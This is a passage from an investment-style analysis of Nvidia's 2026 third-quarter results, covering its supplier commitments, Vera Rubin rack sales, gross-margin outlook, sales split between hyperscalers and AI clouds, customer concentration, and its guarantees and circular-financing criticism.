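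The $390 billion is Nvidia's total outstanding commitments, which it will pay over several years. The direct cost of everything Nvidia sold in the third quarter was about $29 billion, calculated from its revenue and gross margin. At that rate, the commitments would last more than three years. The balance falls whenever suppliers deliver, so Nvidia must have signed more than $111 billion in new commitments during the quarter. If deliveries roughly matched the cost of goods sold, the new commitments came to about $140 billion.

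Nvidia's growth plans explain much of this. Its revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion if the fourth quarter meets the midpoint of its forecast. Growth of 75% would take fiscal 2028 revenue to about $741 billion. At the 72% to 73% gross margin Nvidia expects that year, its direct costs would be around $204 billion, on top of about $37 billion in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027. That leaves about $150 billion of the commitments for the period after January 2028. These figures are rough because some direct costs are not purchases from suppliers and some commitments may be for other things. Kerravala reports that the supply agreements run to the end of the decade, which is consistent with this estimate.

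Memory is another large part of the total, though its exact size is uncertain. An August Tom's Hardware headline, *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*, implies that memory made up more than half of Nvidia's $279 billion in supply commitments. But total commitments also rose by $160 billion that quarter, from $119 billion, so the figure may be the increase in all commitments, driven largely by memory, rather than the amount committed to memory alone.

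Shilov reported in November that Nvidia's commitments had reached $540 billion. That total includes promises to customers, such as guarantees for AI clouds, as well as the $390 billion for suppliers.

#### What buying ahead achieved

Ordering early gave Nvidia priority with its suppliers. A memory or packaging company needs a year or more to build a new plant and takes a large risk if it builds without firm orders. Huang made this argument on Nvidia's November 2025 call, a year before the Vera Rubin results. On the call, covered in PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects ‘AI Bubble’ After Record Q3 Results*, he said the company had been planning "for many years" with its partners in fabrication, memory, packaging and assembly, and that suppliers could "take it to the bank", referring to Nvidia's ability to honor long-term commitments. According to Huang, this had let Nvidia secure components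 before shortages reached the rest of the industry.

Given the lead times, few parts that Nvidia ordered between August and October, Vera Rubin's first quarter of sales, could have reached a customer by October 25. The racks sold in those months were made mainly from parts ordered in spring or earlier, when total commitments were much lower. The latest increase in commitments, from $279 billion to $390 billion, secures supply for later sales, including those of Vera Rubin's successors.

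#### What Nvidia would owe if demand fell

If customers stopped buying, Nvidia could lose less than $390 billion, depending on the terms of its supply contracts, which are mostly confidential. In the chip industry, a buyer can often delay or cancel an order for a fee if the supplier has not started work. Other contracts require the buyer to pay for an agreed quantity even if it does not take the goods, and a buyer who has reserved capacity may lose a deposit. Nvidia would also receive parts for some of the money, and could use them later or sell them at a lower price.

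The loss could still reach Nvidia's accounts quickly. Under US accounting rules, a company must recognize a loss on a firm purchase commitment as soon as it expects to sell the goods for less than they will cost. Nvidia did this in the quarter ending in July 2022, after demand for its graphics cards fell. It took about $1.3 billion of charges, mainly for inventory and purchase commitments that exceeded the demand it then expected. Its gross margin that quarter was 43.5%.

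Nvidia's present commitments are far larger, and so is its business. If its revenue stayed at $424 billion a year from fiscal 2028, with the same gross margin of 72% to 73%, its direct costs would be about $117 billion a year. The commitments left after January 2027 would cover three years of those costs. Generic memory might keep its value over that time, but parts made specifically for Vera Rubin probably wouldn't, because Nvidia plans a new platform every year. A slowdown in growth could therefore be expensive even if sales didn't fall.

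### Doubts before the launch

The most prominent reports of delay in summer 2026 were about Kyber, a new rack design for Rubin Ultra, the GPU that follows Rubin. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) covers an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which attributed the delay to problems with the midplane, a large circuit board that connects the parts of the rack. SemiAnalysis also said Nvidia had dropped a stopgap design after customers objected.

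Nine days later Huang promised to deliver "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin, and the company said its roadmap was intact. Shilov (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that Huang did not address the reported Kyber delay. Because the two products share the Rubin name, a reader could easily take the promise as an answer to the report, or the report as a warning about the NVL72.

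The third-quarter result provides no evidence about Kyber, because the NVL72 uses an older rack design called Oberon. In November, Nvidia still planned to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027. That plan doesn't necessarily contradict SemiAnalysis, because Nvidia could sell Rubin Ultra GPUs in Oberon racks first and introduce Kyber in 2028. But James notes that Nvidia would then have no proven way to link more of the new GPUs than an Oberon rack can hold.

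The result largely confirms that the NVL72 was on schedule. In June, Mujtaba expected the platform to start regular operation in the third quarter. Nvidia began sales in that quarter and came close to its revenue forecast. A serious shortage of any essential part would have made that impossible, since a rack can't run without memory or switches.

The GPU's memory turned out slower than planned, as CUDO Compute had warned it might. The lower speed may have helped Nvidia keep to the schedule, because a factory can deliver more usable memory stacks when the buyer relaxes the speed requirement. Nvidia has not confirmed that this was the reason. One quarter of sales is also too little evidence to judge how reliable the racks will be after a year or two of constant use.

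### Gross margin and its forecast

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, down from 75.0% in the previous quarter and up from 73.4% a year earlier, according to the company's release. A new product usually lowers gross margin at first because early production wastes more parts and needs more testing. Vera Rubin supplied up to 17.3% of revenue, yet the company-wide margin fell only 0.2 percentage points from the previous quarter.

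If all of Nvidia's other products had together kept the previous quarter's margin of 75.0%, Vera Rubin's own margin would have been about 74%:

(74.8 − 0.827 × 75.0) ÷ 0.173 ≈ 73.8

That assumption may be wrong. 东方财富网 reports that a favorable mix of products lifted Nvidia's adjusted (non-GAAP) margin to 74.9%, above the company's forecast. More profitable sales of other products could have hidden a lower margin on Vera Rubin. Timing may also have helped, because Nvidia counts the cost of a part when it sells the finished product. Racks sold in September could contain memory that Nvidia bought at spring prices.

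Nvidia forecasts a gross margin of 71% to 72% for the fourth quarter. At the midpoint, which is 3.3 percentage points below the third quarter's margin, direct costs would rise 13%, from 25.2 cents to 28.5 cents per dollar of revenue. On the revenue Nvidia expects, the extra 3.3 cents per dollar would total about $4.3 billion.

In its release, Nvidia did not say how much of the forecast decline was due to memory prices, Vera Rubin or other causes. Its statements suggest that costs in general contributed. In November 2025, Kress warned that components and manufacturing would become more expensive in fiscal 2027, according to PYMNTS. She expected cheaper production, a better product mix and shorter production times to offset part of the increase. A year later, Shilov reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. Blackwood points to the growing share of complete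 racks, which combine processors with memory, networking and other parts that have different cost structures.

Vera Rubin's growing share of sales is unlikely to explain the whole decline. If it rises to a third of revenue in the fourth quarter and the margin on everything else stays at 75%, Vera Rubin's margin would have to be about 64.5% to bring the company's average down to 71.5%. That would be about nine points below the third-quarter estimate, at a stage when production normally becomes cheaper. Either Vera Rubin's margin was already well below 74% in the third quarter, or the cost of its parts is rising.

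Memory prices are high enough to have such an effect. Based on Bernstein's June figures, the HBM4 in one rack would cost about $750,000 more at the prices it expected by 2027 than at June prices. That is nearly 14% of the roughly $5.5 million that Nvidia might earn from a rack's GPUs, CPUs and switches. If Nvidia had to absorb the full increase, and Vera Rubin made up a third of its revenue, its margin would fall by about 4.5 percentage points. Earlier contracts may protect it from some of the rise, and prices may not yet have reached the level Bernstein expected. But the suppliers are in a strong position. Morales reports that Micron's gross margin had reached 86.25%, higher than Nvidia's.

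The extra week in the fourth quarter and costs connected with Nvidia's transition will raise operating expenses, according to 东方财富网. These costs are included in the company's forecast but don't affect gross margin.

Kress had aimed for a gross margin in the mid-70% range in fiscal 2027. The full-year margin would be about 73.9%, slightly below that range, based on the 75.0% reported for each of the first two quarters, the third-quarter result and the fourth-quarter forecast. Nvidia describes the fourth quarter as the low point and expects 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, so it doesn't expect a full recovery that year. The size of the recovery will depend partly on Nvidia's new prices, which management was confident about on the November call but left room to adjust in response to competition.

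## Sales to the largest cloud companies

Nvidia's Hyperscale revenue, which comes from the largest cloud and internet companies, rose 23% from the previous quarter to $60.1 billion. On the November call, Kress attributed the increase to Vera Rubin's ramp-up and continued strength in Grace Blackwell, according to 东方财富网. Nvidia didn't break down Vera Rubin's nearly $20 billion by customer group, but the hyperscalers probably accounted for a little over half.

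### Hyperscale growth

Before Vera Rubin went on sale, Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers was growing more slowly than its revenue from other data-center customers. In the second quarter, Hyperscale revenue rose 13% and revenue from the other group, AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise, rose 25%, according to remarks by Kress that the investor Tunguz quoted on his blog. In the third quarter, Hyperscale revenue grew faster.

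| Customer group | Second-quarter revenue | Third-quarter revenue | Increase (calculated) | Growth in second quarter | Growth in third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | $48.7 billion | $60.1 billion | $11.4 billion | 13% | 23% |
| AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise | $40.3 billion | $47.5 billion | $7.2 billion | 25% | 18% |
| All Data Center | $89.0 billion | $107.6 billion | $18.6 billion | 18% (calculated) | 21% |

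The timing suggests that hyperscalers took a large part of the first racks. Nvidia also gives priority to customers with finished buildings and secure funding, which favors hyperscalers. There is little sign that they held back second-quarter orders to wait for Vera Rubin, which would have made the next quarter's growth look stronger. S&P Global reports that second-quarter Hyperscale revenue was 11.7% above analysts' expectations, while revenue from the other group was 4.1% below them.

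Revenue from the other group rose 195% over the year, according to secwatch.observer. Total Data Center revenue rose 110%, which implies that Hyperscale revenue grew about 71%, from about $35 billion a year earlier. On these figures, hyperscalers' share of Data Center revenue fell from about 69% to 56% over the year, although it rose about one percentage point in the latest quarter.

Kress also said that the hyperscalers' cloud revenue growth had accelerated for six quarters in a row, and that the cloud industry's backlog had reached $2.5 trillion, up from $2 trillion three months earlier. A backlog is the value of contracts that customers have signed but the provider hasn't yet fulfilled. It gives cloud companies a reason to keep buying hardware, but it doesn't measure future orders for Nvidia, because the contracts can run for many years and also pay for storage, software, buildings and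 other companies' chips.

### Deliveries to each company

In August, Kress said that every major hyperscaler had ordered Vera Rubin. Three months later, there was much better evidence of delivery to some of them than to others. Most of this evidence comes from Nvidia's November release, which TechPowerUp reproduces, and none of it includes a rack count.

| Company | Earliest evidence (2026) | Configuration | Status in Nvidia's November release |
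|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | One rack in validation testing, June 10 | NVL72 and separate Vera CPUs | Racks running and available to cloud customers |
| Google | Order, by late August | NVL72, rented out as A5X | Racks running and available to cloud customers |
| Microsoft | Link to the first revenue shipments, August | NVL72 | Racks running |
| Meta | Order, by late August | Vera Rubin and separate Vera CPUs | Plan to expand deployment |
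| Amazon | Order, by late August | Separate Vera CPUs; rack type not stated | Building with Vera CPUs; no mention of racks |

The August orders for Google, Meta and Amazon are an inference from Kress's phrase "every major hyperscaler", since she didn't name the companies.

#### Oracle

Oracle has the longest public record with Vera Rubin. Mujtaba reports that it was one of the first companies to receive Vera CPUs in May. It was testing a rack by June 10.

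By November, Oracle had made both NVL72 systems and Vera CPUs generally available, meaning that it offered them to customers at large rather than only for limited testing.

Nvidia probably counts Oracle's purchases as Hyperscale, because Oracle runs a large public cloud. But Oracle is smaller than Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and descriptions of the category don't always include it. If Nvidia counts Oracle among its other data-center customers instead, some of the best-documented deliveries in this section fall outside Hyperscale.

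#### Google

Google rents out Vera Rubin machines under the name A5X. Nvidia says in its release that A5X is generally available, and it also lists Google Cloud among the partners with NVL72 racks in operation.

Google had probably received some Vera Rubin racks by October 25, although neither statement proves that it was running them by then. Hyperscalers needed about a month to bring Vera Rubin into service, so racks that were running on November 17 had probably arrived by mid-October. Nvidia would normally have recorded their sale in the third quarter. The same reasoning applies to Microsoft and Oracle.

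#### Microsoft

Tom's Hardware mentioned Microsoft in its August 27 report on the first revenue shipments of complete racks. Microsoft was therefore likely an early recipient, but the mention doesn't establish that it received the first rack or more racks than its competitors. Nvidia confirmed in November that NVL72 racks were running at Microsoft Azure, without giving a start date.

Nvidia mentioned general availability for Oracle and Google, but not for Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft might have been using its racks for its own services or for a few large customers at that point. It might also have opened them to all customers, and Nvidia left this out of a short list of highlights. The omission is therefore weak evidence about the size of Microsoft's purchases, especially since a company that gives all its racks to one large customer can buy more than a company that offers a few to everyone.

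#### Amazon

Nvidia's release does not confirm that Amazon had received Vera Rubin racks. Nvidia names Amazon's cloud business, AWS, only as a company building with Vera CPUs, and Kress described AWS as one of the CPU partners Nvidia had announced the previous quarter. She also listed AWS among the companies working with Nvidia on safety software for AI agents, but a company can support that software without owning a rack.

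Amazon may have had Vera Rubin racks even though Nvidia didn't name it among the companies running them. Nvidia introduced that list with the word "including", so it may be incomplete, and Amazon could also have received racks that it was still installing. Amazon's deliveries are unconfirmed, but it had almost certainly ordered racks, because Kress could hardly have said "every major hyperscaler" in August if one of the largest cloud companies had been missing.

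Amazon might have been in less of a hurry to rent out Vera Rubin because it designs its own AI chips, called Trainium, though Google also designs its own and was already renting out Vera Rubin.

#### Meta

Most of the evidence for sales to Meta concerns its plans. Nvidia reported in November that Meta planned to expand its deployment of Vera Rubin, Vera CPUs and Nvidia's networking products, and use them for training, inference and AI agents. Kress connected the plan to Muse, Meta's AI agent, which people in the United States and Canada had installed more than 10 million times within six weeks of its launch.

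The word "expand" could equally mean that Meta already had Vera Rubin racks and wanted more, or that it had enlarged an earlier plan before any racks arrived. Nvidia gave no date or dollar amount for the expansion. Meta uses most of its computers for its own products, so it has less reason than a cloud company to announce when a new machine enters service. Its silence about deliveries is therefore weaker evidence that it had received none than the same silence from Oracle or Google would be.

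Nvidia also reported that Google, Meta and Microsoft had joined Cisco, Visionbay and other companies in developing infrastructure for Vera Rubin. This is engineering work on the equipment around the racks, and a company can take part before it has received any racks.

### How the $20 billion may divide

There are two simple ways to estimate how much Vera Rubin hardware the hyperscalers bought. One assumes that Vera Rubin made up the same share of sales to both customer groups. Hyperscale's part would then match its share of all Data Center revenue:

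$20 billion × (60.1 ÷ 107.6) ≈ $11.2 billion

The other assumes that Vera Rubin sales were proportional to each group's growth over the quarter:

$20 billion × (11.4 ÷ 18.6) ≈ $12.3 billion

This would leave $8.8 billion or $7.7 billion for AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise. Nvidia hasn't confirmed the assumption behind either figure, so their closeness doesn't make them reliable.

Growth is a poor substitute for Vera Rubin sales because customers can buy less of one product when they buy more of another. Suppose a cloud company spent $10 billion on Blackwell in the second quarter, then $7 billion on Blackwell and $5 billion on Vera Rubin in the third. Its spending grew by $2 billion, but it bought $5 billion of Vera Rubin. The correct relationship is:

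Vera Rubin sales = growth in total sales − change in sales of other products

Some replacement of this kind must have happened. The two groups together spent $18.6 billion more than in the previous quarter, which is less than the nearly $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales. If Vera Rubin brought in exactly $20 billion, and almost nothing in the second quarter, data-center sales of everything else fell by about $1.4 billion. If it brought in $19.5 billion, they fell by $0.9 billion. Nvidia didn't report which group bought less.

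The next table shows how the split depends on that missing information. Each row is a calculated scenario in which Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion and sales of other products fell by $1.4 billion overall.

| Change in hyperscalers' purchases of other products | Change in the other group's purchases of other products | Vera Rubin sales to hyperscalers | Vera Rubin sales to the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
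| −$3.0 billion | +$1.6 billion | $14.4 billion | $5.6 billion |
| −$1.4 billion | No change | $12.8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| No change | −$1.4 billion | $11.4 billion | $8.6 billion |
| +$3.0 billion | −$4.4 billion | $8.4 billion | $11.6 billion |

A $3 billion change in hyperscalers' Blackwell orders, about 6% of what they spent in the second quarter, could move their share of Vera Rubin sales from 57% to 72% or 42%. The estimate therefore depends more on small shifts in Blackwell orders than on which of the two simple methods is used.

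Kress's comments make the first and last rows less likely. She described Grace Blackwell sales to hyperscalers as still strong, which she would be unlikely to say if those customers had cut their orders sharply, though she might say it after a small fall. She said the other group's growth came mainly from Vera Rubin deliveries to leading AI clouds and from frontier labs that had begun to build their own data centers. That suggests a substantial number of the first racks went to customers outside Hyperscale, but the last row would require those customers to have cut their other purchases by 11% in a single quarter.

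An estimate of $11 billion to $13 billion in sales to hyperscalers fits these comments best. This is a judgment based on two sentences from a conference call, and $9 billion or $14 billion would also be consistent with everything Nvidia has reported.

One buyer reported paying $7 million to $8 million for a rack. At that price, $11 billion to $13 billion would buy roughly 1,400 to 1,900 racks, or about 100,000 to 134,000 GPUs. That is an average of around 300 to 400 racks for each of the five companies, though they almost certainly didn't buy equal numbers. This estimate has the same weaknesses as the earlier count of all racks.

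### Customers above 10% of revenue

US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. Nvidia makes this disclosure in its quarterly and annual reports. In the second quarter, one customer supplied 16% of Nvidia's revenue, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). That was about $15.4 billion. Over the first half of the fiscal year, three customers supplied 16%, 15% and 13%, or 44% in total.

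These percentages cover the months before Nvidia sold its first production racks of Vera Rubin, so they mainly describe purchases of Blackwell. Nvidia's Form 10-Q for the third quarter should give the equivalent percentages for Vera Rubin's first quarter of sales.

RCR Wireless' *Nvidia says two customers represented 39% of revenue in Q2* reports that two customers supplied 23% and 16% of revenue in the second quarter of fiscal 2026. A year later, the largest customer's share had fallen to 16%, but its purchases had risen from about $10.7 billion to $15.4 billion because Nvidia's total revenue had roughly doubled. Nvidia does not name the largest customer in either quarter, so it may not be the same company.

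All these percentages refer to direct customers, the companies that buy from Nvidia itself. A customer with 16% of revenue may not be Microsoft or Google, because many direct customers build machines for someone else. Direct customers include distributors, server brands and original design manufacturers (ODMs), which assemble machines that other companies will own. A cloud company that gets its racks through an ODM is an indirect customer.

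For example, an ODM might buy $12 billion of GPUs and assemble them into racks for Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Nvidia would report one large direct customer, even though the ODM wouldn't keep any of the machines. A cloud company could also order $12 billion of racks through three ODMs and not appear among the direct customers. A change in the percentages may mean only that cloud companies have moved their orders from one manufacturer to another.

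Direct customers can also be cloud companies. Nvidia's examples of direct customers, as quoted by RCR Wireless in 2025, were manufacturers, distributors and system integrators. By its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia had added cloud service providers and AI model developers, according to its *Segment Information*. Some of these companies buy the parts and assemble the machines themselves or hire another company to do so. The 16% customer in the second quarter could therefore be either an assembler or a hyperscaler.

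Hyperscalers get many of their racks from the ODMs that assemble them, so Nvidia presumably classifies Hyperscale revenue by the company that will own the machine rather than the one that buys from Nvidia directly. The same sale could then count toward both an ODM's share of direct purchases and Hyperscale revenue, so adding the two kinds of figures together, or subtracting one from the other, would be a mistake.

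The concentration matters to investors whoever the direct customers are. Dave Novosel, an analyst at the research firm Gimme Credit, told Fortune (2025) that relying on so few customers was a significant risk, though he thought their large cash reserves and planned spending on data centers reduced it. That reasoning applies better to hyperscalers than to assemblers, which depend on hyperscalers' orders to pay for the parts. The direct percentages can understate the concentration of Nvidia's revenue if two large assemblers serve the same cloud company, or overstate it if one assembler serves ten.

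The third-quarter percentages won't show which customer bought the most Vera Rubin hardware either. Ten percent of Nvidia's revenue for that quarter was about $11.6 billion, more than half of its Vera Rubin revenue. A customer that bought half of all Vera Rubin hardware would have spent at most $10 billion on it and would have needed at least $1.6 billion of other purchases to reach the 10 percent threshold. A customer could also reach the threshold by buying only Blackwell hardware.

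## Sales to AI clouds and frontier labs

Nvidia's revenue from AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise, its category for data-center customers other than the hyperscalers, rose 18% from the previous quarter to $47.5 billion. Secwatch.observer lists a 195% increase from a year earlier, which puts the year-earlier figure at about $16 billion. The category therefore accounted for about $31 billion of the $56 billion year-over-year increase in Data Center revenue.

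According to 东方财富网, Kress attributed the quarterly rise mainly to leading AI clouds receiving Vera Rubin and frontier labs starting to build their own data centers. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most capable AI models. Kress didn't say how much each cause contributed, and the two can overlap because labs may also buy Vera Rubin for their own data centers.

Hyperscalers probably bought $11 billion to $13 billion of the quarter's Vera Rubin systems, which leaves $7 billion to $9 billion for AI clouds and frontier labs. That would buy about 900 to 1,300 racks at the $7 million to $8 million per rack that one buyer reported.

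CoreWeave and Nebius are the only AI clouds that Nvidia named as running Vera Rubin racks. Others, such as Nscale and Verda, appear in its release only as users of separate Vera CPUs. Nvidia's revenue from national computing projects nearly tripled over the year, according to 东方财富网's summary of the call, but Nvidia did not name any of these projects among the sites with racks in operation.

### CoreWeave

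The dates of CoreWeave's Vera Rubin deliveries are better documented than those of any other AI cloud. CoreWeave started up a test rack in June and had the NVL72 available in its cloud by October 1, as Patrizio reported. Nvidia first shipped complete racks for revenue in August, so CoreWeave almost certainly received production racks in August or September, well within Nvidia's third quarter.

Neither company published the number of racks. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier. All of that revenue would have bought about 460 to 520 Vera Rubin racks at the reported price. But CoreWeave also has to pay for electricity, buildings, staff and interest, so it needs outside money to buy hardware on anything close to that scale.

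Most of that money is debt secured on customer contracts. CoreWeave signs a customer to a contract lasting several years, borrows against the contract and the machines it will buy, and repays the loan from the customer's payments. If CoreWeave defaults, the lender can claim both the hardware and the income from it. Unsecured debt gives lenders no such claim, so it depends more on their confidence in the company. CoreWeave has ruled out new unsecured debt for now, but it can still use secured debt, which is mainly how it funds its GPU purchases.

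Dina quotes an analyst who called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". One weakness of the model is that the loans stay the same size while the hardware ages and Nvidia releases a faster platform every year. So far, older machines have kept their value well. Kress said customers had renewed multi-year rentals of Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, at up to twice the original price. Higher prices help CoreWeave only when its contracts come up for renewal, and they may not last if supply catches up with demand.

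In 2025 CoreWeave announced contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with OpenAI and up to $14.2 billion with Meta. Nvidia can therefore record a sale to an AI cloud when the final user is a frontier lab or even a hyperscaler. These contracts predate Vera Rubin and don't show who is using the new racks.

CoreWeave's longer-term plans are much larger than any purchase it could have made in the third quarter. In its results for the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia said it was working with CoreWeave to build more than 5 gigawatts of data centers by 2030. Bernstein estimates about 3,557 racks per gigawatt, so those sites could hold nearly 18,000 Vera Rubin racks, although CoreWeave will probably fill many of the sites with later products. Nvidia also bought $2 billion of CoreWeave shares in January 2026.

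### Nebius

Delivery dates are less certain for Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam. It had racks running by mid-November. If it took a month to install them, as hyperscalers did, they arrived by mid-October and Nvidia probably recorded the sale in the third quarter. If Nebius was much faster, or if only a few early racks were running, the purchase may have added little to the $20 billion.

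Construction delays may also have held back Nebius's purchases. Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) describes the delays in its coverage of the company's third-quarter results. Nvidia gives priority to customers whose sites are ready, so a construction delay can also delay rack deliveries.

Nebius's revenue was $981 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 571% from a year earlier, according to Yicai's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026). It expects capital spending of about $27 billion in 2026, about seven times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027.

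Only part of this money goes to Nvidia. By Bernstein's estimates, racks account for about 68% of the cost of a Vera Rubin data center (3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, out of $47.3 billion). If Nebius divided its spending the same way, it would spend about $18 billion on racks in 2026. Much of that would go to Blackwell, because Vera Rubin was on sale for only part of the year.

Tech.eu reports a leap in profits at Nebius, but ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026) gives a net loss of $37.5 million alongside adjusted EBITDA of $465.8 million. EBITDA excludes interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Interest and depreciation are among the largest costs for a company that borrows heavily to buy machines that lose value. Nebius expects to break even by the end of 2027.

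Like CoreWeave, Nebius relies on large contracts. In September 2025, it announced that Microsoft would rent $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion of capacity through 2031. Nebius said it would pay for the equipment with cash from the deal and debt secured against the contract. Two months later, it announced a contract worth about $3 billion with Meta. Demand from hyperscalers therefore contributes to the revenue that Nvidia reports under AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise.

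### What the frontier labs buy and rent

A frontier lab can buy Nvidia systems for its own data center or rent time on systems that a cloud company owns. Nvidia presumably counts revenue from a lab's purchases under AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise. If the lab rents instead, the category depends on which cloud company owns the systems.

| Lab | Systems for its own use | Rented capacity |
|---|---|---|
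| OpenAI | Building with Vera CPUs; future tenant of a data-center campus in Ohio | CoreWeave, Microsoft, Oracle and others |
| Anthropic | Early Vera CPUs in May 2026; no Vera Rubin racks named | Microsoft Azure and other cloud providers |
| SpaceXSI | Vera Rubin racks "coming online soon"; Vera CPUs | None named by Nvidia |

SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI division, is the clearest example of a lab buying Vera Rubin racks. Nvidia's wording in November suggests that SpaceXSI already had at least some of them, but they could have arrived after the quarter closed on October 25.

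There is less evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic bought racks. Both received some of the first Vera CPUs in May, according to coverage that Mujtaba linked to, but a few early processors are a small purchase. Kress didn't name the labs that were starting to build data centers, but her description fits OpenAI or Anthropic better than SpaceXSI, which already had large data centers of its own in Memphis.

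OpenAI's largest known project with Nvidia's support is in Piketon, Ohio. SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, plans to lease data centers there to OpenAI with 4.25 gigawatts of power for IT equipment. At 220 kilowatts per rack, that would supply about 19,000 Vera Rubin racks, several times the number Nvidia sold in the third quarter. The actual number would be lower because storage and other equipment also need power, and OpenAI will probably use later platforms in the last buildings to open.

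### The 15% estimate

Kress expects the major frontier labs to supply about 15% of Nvidia's Data Center revenue this year. She didn't give a dollar amount, but if "this year" means fiscal 2027 and the fourth quarter matches Nvidia's forecast, Data Center revenue will be about $393 billion and the labs' share about $59 billion.

In 东方财富网's abridged translation, Kress also doesn't say whether the 15% includes systems that cloud companies buy and rent to the labs. If it covers only direct purchases, the labs would account for about a third of all AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise revenue this fiscal year. That seems high for a group that was only starting to build its own data centers, even allowing for SpaceXSI's earlier purchases, so the 15% probably includes at least some rented capacity.

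The 15% figure is unlikely to include everything the labs use. Nvidia can count a rack as OpenAI's if a cloud company orders it for an OpenAI contract. This is harder when a lab rents part of a shared pool, or when a cloud company's customers use the lab's models on the cloud company's own machines. Kress's phrase "major frontier labs" may also leave out smaller labs and those inside larger companies, such as Google DeepMind. Frontier models could therefore account for well over 15% of the demand for Nvidia's hardware.

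The estimate covers all Data Center products over a full year, so it can't be used to calculate Vera Rubin sales to the labs. The labs may have taken a much larger or smaller share of the first racks than of Nvidia's overall sales, so their part of the $20 billion could be far from 15 percent, or $3 billion.

### The circular-financing objection

Critics say Nvidia helps pay for its own sales, a practice they call circular financing. For example, Nvidia invested in Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on Microsoft Azure, and Microsoft buys Nvidia systems for Azure. Some of the money Nvidia invested could therefore return to it as Hyperscale revenue.

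The criticism was already prominent in August. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) presents the forecast of 70% growth as an attempt to silence the criticism. The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter* estimates that Nvidia had put roughly $50 billion into frontier labs. Tunguz (2026) counts $101 billion in shares that Nvidia holds in AI startups and AI clouds, and the research firm Hudson Labs adds Nvidia's agreements to rent computing capacity from cloud companies.

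| Kind of support | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Investments in frontier labs | About $50 billion | The Next Web, August |
| Shares in AI startups and AI clouds, probably including frontier labs | $101 billion | Tunguz, August |
| Agreements to rent capacity from cloud companies | $29 billion | Hudson Labs, for the second quarter |
| Bills that customers hadn't yet paid | $63 billion | Tunguz, August |
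| Guarantees | Up to $118 billion | November, for the third quarter |

These amounts shouldn't be added together, because the first two rows probably overlap and the value of shares can rise without Nvidia investing more. The unpaid bills include those of hyperscalers that could easily pay, but they are still relevant because Tunguz calculates that Nvidia's average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days. At the second quarter's rate of sales, those 15 days amount to about $16 billion of additional short-term credit.

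Nvidia can properly count sales to companies it invests in as revenue. Under US accounting rules, a company must deduct payments to a customer from its revenue unless it gets something of equal value in return, and shares bought at a fair price meet that test. Critics question how much these customers would buy without Nvidia's support, and what would happen in a downturn. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia could lose sales, see its shares in customers lose value, and have to pay on its guarantees at the same time.

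This also weakens an argument Kress made in August, when she told analysts that customers beyond the hyperscalers would make up roughly half of Nvidia's data-center business. Fortune presented her statement as a rebuttal to talk of an AI bubble. In the third quarter, those customers made up 44%. A broad customer base reduces Nvidia's dependence on a few large companies, but it does so less if the new customers rely on Nvidia's backing or on contracts with those same companies.

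The labs also have a growing income of their own. According to Kress, Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October. That figure projects a recent rate of sales over a full year, and the revenue has to cover all of Anthropic's costs. But it is larger than Nvidia's total investment in all the frontier labs, so Anthropic, at least, could pay for a great deal of computing without Nvidia's help.

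### How the guarantees work

A data center developer usually borrows much of the cost and repays it from the tenant's rent. Lenders hesitate if the tenant has a short credit history. Nvidia can solve this by promising to cover certain losses if the tenant stops paying. The developer can then borrow more cheaply, and Nvidia pays nothing as long as the tenant keeps paying.

The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* describes the Ohio agreement as a residual value guaranty. In a typical residual value guaranty, the guarantor pays the difference if a property is worth less than an agreed amount. If a developer still had $10 billion to recover on a building when its tenant left, and the building was then worth $7 billion, the guarantor would owe $3 billion. The exact terms in Ohio may differ.

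The Ohio guarantee covers the costs of data centers, power supply and transmission up to $105 billion, or about $25 billion per gigawatt of IT load. Bernstein's estimates imply that a complete Vera Rubin site costs about $61 billion per gigawatt, including about $19 billion for everything except the computer racks. The cap is therefore consistent with a guarantee for buildings and power, but far too low to include the racks. OpenAI or another company would still have to finance those.

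Nvidia's potential support for the Ohio sites takes effect gradually as the developer builds them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Hudson Labs reports that the support then falls as the tenant makes lease payments over 20 years. Since the tenant may be paying rent on the first buildings before the last ones open, Nvidia's exposure may never reach the full $105 billion.

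### From $118 billion to $540 billion

In August, Nvidia's maximum exposure under guarantees was $108.5 billion. The Ohio project accounted for up to $105 billion of this, and leases by AI clouds for $3.5 billion (Jon Peddie Research, 2026). By November, the maximum had risen to $118 billion. If the Ohio part was still $105 billion, all other guarantees had grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in one quarter. These other guarantees were much smaller than the Ohio one but more relevant to Vera Rubin's first customers, since AI clouds were already installing racks.

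Supply commitments make up most of the $540 billion that Shilov reports for all of Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers.

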